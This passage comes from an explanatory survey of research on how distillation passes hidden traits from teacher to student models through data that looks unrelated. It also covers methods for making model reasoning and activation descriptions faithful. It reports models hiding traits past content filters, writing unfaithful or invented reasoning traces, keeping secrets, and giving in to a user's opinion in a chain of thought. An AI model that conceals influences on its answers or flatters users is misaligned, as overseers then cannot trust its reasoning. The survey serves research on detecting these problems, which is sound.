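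Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its number output is a × b, and its liking for owls is a. Teacher and student both start with a = 1 and b = 1, so the number output is 1. Training then increases the teacher's liking for owls, which raises a to 1.2 and the number output to 1.2. The change in the teacher's weights is d = (0.2, 0).

The student sees only the target of 1.2. At its starting point, raising either weight slightly raises the number output by the same amount, so J = (1, 1) and Jd = 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student moves by:

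0.5 × 0.2 × (1, 1) = (0.1, 0.1)

The student's number output is now 1.21, close to the target, and its liking for owls has risen from 1 to 1.1, half the teacher's increase. The inner product is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.02, which equals 0.5 × 0.2². The student's b has also changed, while the teacher's did not, so the student isn't a copy of the teacher.

Now suppose a different student starts with a = −1 and b = −1. Its number output is also 1, but raising either weight now lowers the output. Its derivatives are (−1, −1), and it moves by:

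0.5 × 0.2 × (−1, −1) = (−0.1, −0.1)

Its number output is again 1.21, so it imitates the teacher's numbers exactly as well as the first student did, but its owl preference has fallen from −1 to −1.1.

If the student's derivatives are K and the two models start with the same outputs, the inner product is η(Kd) · (Jd), which can be negative because Kd and Jd may point in opposite directions. If the models' outputs also differ at the start, much of the student's training will go into removing that difference, which is unrelated to owls.

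### From one step to thousands

The theorem covers a single small step, but real students take thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps will stay aligned with the teacher's change.

Kitkana and Arora checked this in the digit experiment. On 78% of training steps, imitating the spare outputs also pushed the student towards better digit recognition. The push was tiny, because the directions that improved imitation and digit recognition were almost at right angles (average cosine similarity 0.0075). When the researchers removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, though the student still matched the spare outputs equally well. This is good evidence that many small pushes add up to the effect. But the researchers left in the steps that made digit recognition worse, so the test may exaggerate how much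 the effect depended on the helpful ones.

The owl experiment fits the theorem's assumptions less closely. The teacher got its preference from a prompt, so the teacher and student had the same weights and d was zero. The theorem applies only if the prompt acts much like a change in the weights.

The student also trained on sampled text instead of the teacher's exact outputs. If the sampling is faithful and nothing is filtered out, the training step averaged over many samples is the same as a step towards the teacher's probabilities, but each sample is noisy. Dubiński and colleagues found that a student can learn much less from samples. They trained a language model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated network, then used it as the teacher by training a student on unrelated text it generated. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens,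 its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. When it learned from the sampled words alone, its predictions explained none of the variation.

The theorem therefore shows why data can transmit a trait without containing any reference to it, and why a shared starting point should help. It doesn't predict how strong the effect will be or explain why some traits pass more easily than others.

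### What carries the trait

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues later traced much of the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. When they excluded these positions from training, most of the transfer disappeared.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose how the trait gets from the data into the student. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average change that a prompt such as "You love cats" made to the teacher's hidden states, and found that training on the number sequences the teacher wrote changed the student's hidden states in a similar direction. When they removed this change from the teacher while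 it wrote the sequences, the student picked up almost none of the preference. When they removed the student's own change after training, the student lost more than half of its preference.

In this account, the change makes the model talk about cats and also alters the numbers it picks, through connections peculiar to that model. A filter removes the talk of cats and leaves the numbers. The student learns to produce similar numbers by making the same internal change, and so begins to favour cats. A fixed addition to the hidden states is similar to a small change in the weights, so this account also brings prompted teachers closer to the cases the theorem covers.

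It also explains why some traits don't pass on. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For four of them, adding the vector directly to the model did not change its preferences, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports the idea of accidental connections, because adding random noise to the weights teacher and student shared made the transfer stronger.

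A single vector probably doesn't explain all of the transfer. Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to count letters in a list of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, removed anything to do with letters or spelling, and trained a student on the rest. In the most successful version, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Accuracy with the best steering vector they found was 48.8%. When the count was higher than any in the teacher's training, the student got 11.1% of answers right, while steering produced no right answers. They added their vector at only one layer and one position in the text, so a less restricted one might have done better.

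In the letter-counting result, the student acquired part of a skill without seeing an example or a description of it. A student whose weights move towards its teacher's could acquire the teacher's method even if the text doesn't convey it, though this result doesn't show that the student counts letters as its teacher does. Stanton and colleagues similarly found that student image classifiers matched their teachers almost perfectly only if they started close enough to the teachers' weights.

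### Does it depend on how the student is trained?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from a particular training method, LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA's rank sets how many independent directions each block of weights can change in. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

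Feng and colleagues showed that the first finding came from using the same learning rate at every rank. With the best rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 LoRA student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. But with 500,000 sequences, the fully trained student also acquired the preference strongly. LoRA therefore makes the effect much easier to produce, but the effect doesn't depend on it.

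Feng and colleagues suggest that a restricted student has to find a simple change that fits all the data, such as loving cats. An unrestricted student can memorise individual lists instead, though this gets harder as the number of lists grows. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that produced the most transfer, so their percentages are better evidence of how much transfer is possible than of how much is typical.

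### Does the teacher need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that subliminal learning occurs only if teacher and student share a base model. Their one apparent exception, transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably occurred because both models came from the same earlier version. Dubiński and colleagues also found no transfer between different base models. A Nemotron model trained on the letter-counting Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5% at counting letters, compared with 9.3% for one trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers.

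*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the condition more thoroughly with small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. Some pairs started from the same random weights but were then trained on different text, or on the same text in a different order, so their base models differed. The researchers trained students on number sequences and counted a success when the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. Chance would rarely produce successes in more than about 6% of runs.

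| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different random weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same random weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
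| OLMo, different random weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore pass between different base models, even through numbers. But the effect was usually far weaker, and in Pythia the strongest cases often followed long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. The theorem doesn't guarantee transfer between models with different starting weights, but it doesn't rule it out.

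Some of the weak transfer may come from how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training lists with random ones that appeared as often as the teacher's. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, but with OLMo only 5% to 36% did. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect in larger models, so the signal seems to differ between models.

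Transfer between different models was much more common when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, those probabilities included ones for animal names, which are related to a preference for bears. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from training in a related test, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, though some still passed between copies of the same model.

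The same doubt applies to transfer through ordinary prose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. But Feng and colleagues report that such data keeps subtle traces of the teacher's preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading the data.

The shared-base condition therefore does not hold as a strict rule, but it remains a good guide to where strong transfer occurs through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

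### What a filter can't rule out

A filter that checks meaning can't guarantee that a trait is absent, because the trait may lie in how often harmless things appear. Suppose a teacher starts 12% of its lists with a 7, while the same model without its prompt does so 10% of the time. No single list would look odd, but among 10,000 lists, about 1,200 would start with a 7 instead of 1,000, a difference far too large to be chance. Someone with lists from the unprompted model could notice the extra sevens, but couldn't tell from them that the trait involved owls.

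Hidden traits can sometimes be detected. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites researchers who recovered a teacher's trait from its data by optimising a prompt, and it describes a way to identify traits from the changes in a student's weights. Both methods require more than reading the data and looking for problems.

In reasoning distillation, a student can therefore learn more from traces than a reader can see in them. People could check every step of a trace, find it true and relevant, and still not know what else the student will learn from thousands like it. The risk is probably greatest when the student and teacher share a base model. It should be smaller when their bases differ, as with the Qwen and Llama models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, although subtle clues in the prose could still affect those students.

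Developers can test the student for unwanted traits, but a test may miss them if it is run under different conditions from training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, with its standard system prompt in place, on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. When they asked the student about its favourite animal with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers. Without the prompt, it did so in about 13%, not much more than the 9% before training.

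## Can reasoning be passed on more faithfully?

Researchers have tried training models to explain themselves better, training other models to describe what happens inside them, and changing what student models learn from in distillation. Only some of this work aims at faithfulness. The rest aims to make student models more accurate, and can succeed even if the reasoning it passes on is invented.

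### Rewarding explanations that predict the model

If a good explanation helps an observer predict a model's other answers, developers can reward a model for writing explanations that do so. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) presents a training method based on this idea. In one version, a model answers a two-option question that contains a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and then answers the same question without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue and the first model's chain of thought and answer, then predicts what the first model answered without the cue.

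If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own chain of thought to state the cue's influence openly. It has ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction. Training then makes the text that worked more likely and the text that failed less likely. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the loss is:

L = −R log P(text that worked) − 0.4 R log(1 − P(text that failed))

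The weight R depends on whether the chain of thought helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone. The method doesn't discourage the model from following cues. It also doesn't reward the model for always saying that a cue influenced its answer, because saying so falsely would mislead the simulator too.

Hase and Potts scored the results with the G-mean, √(recall × specificity). Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as not cue-driven. A simulator that never labeled an answer as cue-driven would have perfect specificity but zero recall, so it would score zero.

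Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points for GPT-OSS 120B on four sets of questions. On one set, about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. (The abstract reports a gain of 35 "accuracy points", but the results use G-mean.) Asking Qwen3-235B for faithful reasoning, or even describing the test to it, produced scores at least 25 points lower than training did.

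The second evaluation used no planted cues. A language model wrote related questions, such as one about a mixture of gases instead of a mixture of minerals, and the researchers kept those the simulator would have answered differently from the model. Training improved the simulator's predictions by only about 2 percentage points, and did not improve them at all on a broad test of knowledge.

The method also failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, but from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer. Training carried over to persuasive cues the model had not seen before, but not between cues and ordinary related questions. The models therefore seem to have learned to report one kind of influence, not to describe their reasoning in general.

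### Did the explanation change, or the behaviour?

A model can become more predictable because its explanations improve or because its behaviour changes to match them. For example, a model's false claim that it defers to professors would become true if the model started deferring to them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* suggests that developers could deliberately train a model to match its explanations, since an explanation may describe how the model ought to behave even if it is wrong about how the model behaves now.

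To separate these possibilities, Hase and Potts had the simulator predict the model's answers without the chain of thought. Its score on the cue tests stayed about the same throughout training, so they attribute the gains there to better chains of thought. On two of the four sets of ordinary related questions, the simulator also improved without the chain of thought, so the model's answers had become easier to predict. On the other two, the chain's contribution grew from 1.5 percentage points to 2.4 and 3.

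For cues, this check is weaker than it looks, because the G-mean doesn't depend on how often the cues work. If training made the model follow the professor twice as often and admit it every time, the score without the chain of thought might not move. Training could easily make the model defer more, because it writes its chain of thought before its answer and is likely to defer once it has written that it will. A more direct check is to compare how often the model follows cues before and after training.

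In one published example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat her husband's last donut, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS 120B noted the user's opinion, reasoned that eating the donut was a minor matter, and answered no. (The printed reasoning mentions the opinion, although Hase and Potts say it doesn't.) After training, the model first argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

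The new text is more informative because it shows that the model would have said yes without the user's opinion. But the model may never have reached one answer and then abandoned it. The reward requires only that the simulator can work out the other answer, so the account of how the model got from one to the other could be as fictional as Claude's claim to have carried the 1.

### Describing hidden states in words

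Researchers can also train a second model to describe the first model's hidden states, or activations, rather than rely on the first model's own account. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. In LatentQA, researchers give a model a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. They then train a copy of the model to answer questions about the activations, such as what tone the assistant takes.

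Karvonen and colleagues expanded the training to about a million examples. They added yes/no questions about texts and a task in which the describing model, or oracle, predicts the words that came before or after a recorded passage. To pass an activation v to the oracle, they put a placeholder in its prompt and change the placeholder's hidden state h after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

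Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying the result by the length of h makes it as long as h, the state it is added to. The oracle can therefore take activations from different layers without further adjustment.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models played a game in which they gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle had never trained on activations from such models. It named the secret word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier tool for examining a model's internals did so 4% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles tend to answer even when they have little basis for an answer. An oracle's own computation is also hidden, so users have to trust one opaque model's description of another.

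*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trains an explainer to predict the results of experiments on a model. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B completes "Paris is the capital of" after researchers replace part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, for instance to Italy. In another, it predicts whether and how an answer would change if a hint were removed from the question. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

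| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Replacing internal activity | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that a model handles activations in its own format more easily than a different model does, and that this advantage doesn't require introspection. Another of the researchers' results fits this explanation. When explainers described patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of that model scored 76%, its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77%, and Qwen3-8B scored 70%, so a similar model seems to have done as well as an identical one.

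Whether the explainer introspects may not matter to someone who wants a correct explanation. It matters more that the questions are narrow. An explainer could simulate itself and correctly predict the effect of removing a hint, but the reader still wouldn't know how the model used the hint.

### Does the description come from the activations?

A model's activations preserve much of the text it has read. A second model asked to describe those activations might therefore recover the text and answer from its own knowledge, without learning anything about the first model's computation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three ways.

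The first test checked whether a describing model needs the target model's activations to answer questions about what the target read. In a typical task, the target model reads about the United States and the describing model is asked for the country's currency. Across six sets of such questions, a version of Llama 3.1 trained with LatentQA to answer from activations was right 64% of the time. The ordinary version, which received only the text and the question, was also right 64% of the time. In the second test, a model was trained to rebuild the original text from the activations, and an ordinary model answered from the rebuilt text. On most of the sets, this worked about as well as LatentQA.

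The last test used facts that only one of the two models had been trained on. The researchers invented people with made-up countries and favourite foods, and trained the target model on their biographies. The describing model, which had not seen the biographies, got every question wrong. When the researchers instead trained only the describing model on a similar set of biographies, it answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly from the activations of a target that had never seen them. Each category had at most ten possible answers, so some of these answers were probably correct by chance. But a model that reported only information from the target should not have given them.

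Karvonen and colleagues responded by testing their oracles on invented people with ordinary preferences, such as a liking for pizza. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. On a similar test, Li and colleagues' LatentQA model had scored between 0% and 8%, depending on the category. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%, although the broader training made no clear difference for that model.

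The secret-word game is better evidence, because the prompts never mentioned the word. In another secret-keeping test, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal tool. That result is less convincing because the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, and an oracle that recovered the prompt might have been able to decode it.

Descriptions of activations can contain information that isn't in the input, but a reader can't tell from a description where that information came from. Tests therefore need to compare the descriptions with those of a model that sees only the text. Changes to training may also help. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes some of the problems to the training data and proposes feeding in activations from several layers and positions. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found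 that ordinary fine-tuning taught models to report on an internal state without using that state. Altering the state during training reduced the problem, presumably because a report that didn't use the state would then be wrong.

### Making the student use its reasoning

The standard loss for reasoning distillation doesn't require the student's answer to depend on its trace. SCOTT, a method from 2023, adds training examples that make the student follow the trace. The teacher writes reasoning for a wrong answer as well as for the right one, and the student learns to give whichever answer the reasoning supports. For 36 + 59, one trace might carry the 1 and end in 95, while another drops it and ends in 85. Both examples have the same question, so the student can't predict the answer without using the trace.

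This method aims at faithfulness, but only in the student's own reasoning. The teacher writes rationales for answers it has been given, so they may not resemble how it would have solved the problem. The cue tests on R1's students also suggested that a trace can lead to the answer while leaving out what influenced the trace.

### Adapting traces to the student

Other methods change the traces so that a particular student learns more from them. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) have the student make four attempts at a question about several documents, and a second model edits the best attempt to fit the documents. If that attempt was wrong, the second model also gets the right answer. An untrained copy of the student then reads each version, and the researchers keep the one that makes the copy most confident of the right answer, provided the copy also gives that answer.

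They trained Qwen3-8B on the MuSiQue question set and tested it on that set and others. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Training | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| Adapted traces | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

Adapted traces did little better than answers alone on MuSiQue, but much better on the two datasets the student had not trained on. The comparison with the student's own traces is less fair, because those covered only 1,466 questions, while the adapted traces covered 3,691.

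The editor changed only about 1% of the tokens in correct attempts and about 30% in the ones it repaired. Much of the training text was therefore the student's own writing, so this method passes on little of the editor's reasoning. Li and colleagues say they treat traces "only as teaching targets" and acknowledge that a trace can lead the student to the right answer even if the steps in the trace are incorrect. The method is meant to produce accurate answers, and its results should be judged on that basis.

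*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) goes further and discards the teacher's reasoning. A generator model takes a question and the teacher's answer, and writes a trace in the style of the student's model family that ends in that answer. Wang trained a student on 5,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, once with the original traces and once with invented ones. The invented traces produced higher scores on two coding tests, 68.3% against 64.6% on one and 59.5% against 52.4% on the other.

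Each version had only one training run, and scores on the first test were very unstable. With the original traces, the student's score fell from 66.5% to 33.5% during training before recovering, so a lead of 3.7 points means little. The lead on the second test held at every checkpoint. The paper also advertises a service that sells such traces, which is another reason to wait for an independent replication.

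### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Developers could also reject traces with faulty steps, even if the answer is right. Nwadike and colleagues argue for evaluating whether steps are valid and faithful, because accuracy on final answers doesn't show where a model's reasoning succeeded or failed. Checking the steps would catch some of the unsupported ones that the standard recipe keeps.

Filtering the teacher's traces may not be enough. In the medical study by Jiang and colleagues, the teacher's steps were fairly reliable, but the student still learned to write many more false steps than the teacher did. Developers would have to check the student's steps on new questions too, and even then they would mainly be checking whether the steps are valid, not whether they are faithful.

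### Training against an imperfect measure

All these methods need a score, and training can raise it without making the text more faithful. In Counterfactual Simulation Training, one accurate sentence about the cue can earn the full reward, and nothing penalises false claims in the rest of the chain if the simulator still predicts correctly. Invented traces from Wang's generator scored higher than real ones when an independent model rated how likely traces were to be genuine. Real traces averaged 0.66 and invented ones 0.68, and the average for invented traces rose to 0.82 when a critic model picked the best of four.

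The problem has a simple mathematical form in natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic. One model turns an activation h into a description z, and another turns the description back into an activation, R(z). Training minimises the average of:

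‖h − R(z)‖²

This avoids the need for correct descriptions to train on. But suppose the first model wrote "rain" whenever the activation represented doubt, and the second learned to read "rain" as doubt. They could rebuild the activation perfectly from a false description. Both start as copies of an ordinary language model, which probably keeps their vocabulary close to normal English, but the loss doesn't require it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general objection that a successful reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information, not that it is true.

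According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions contain demonstrably false claims about the input, and training doesn't reduce the rate. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. A simulation test alone would have shown only the improvement. Chen's alternative rewards a description for capturing the whole range of activations that fit it, instead of a single best guess. This slowed the growth of unsupported details without losing the predictive gains.

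Developers can detect this kind of drift if they keep some tests out of the training objective. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled the model, or expose a fabrication. Every score improved early in training, but some later fell.
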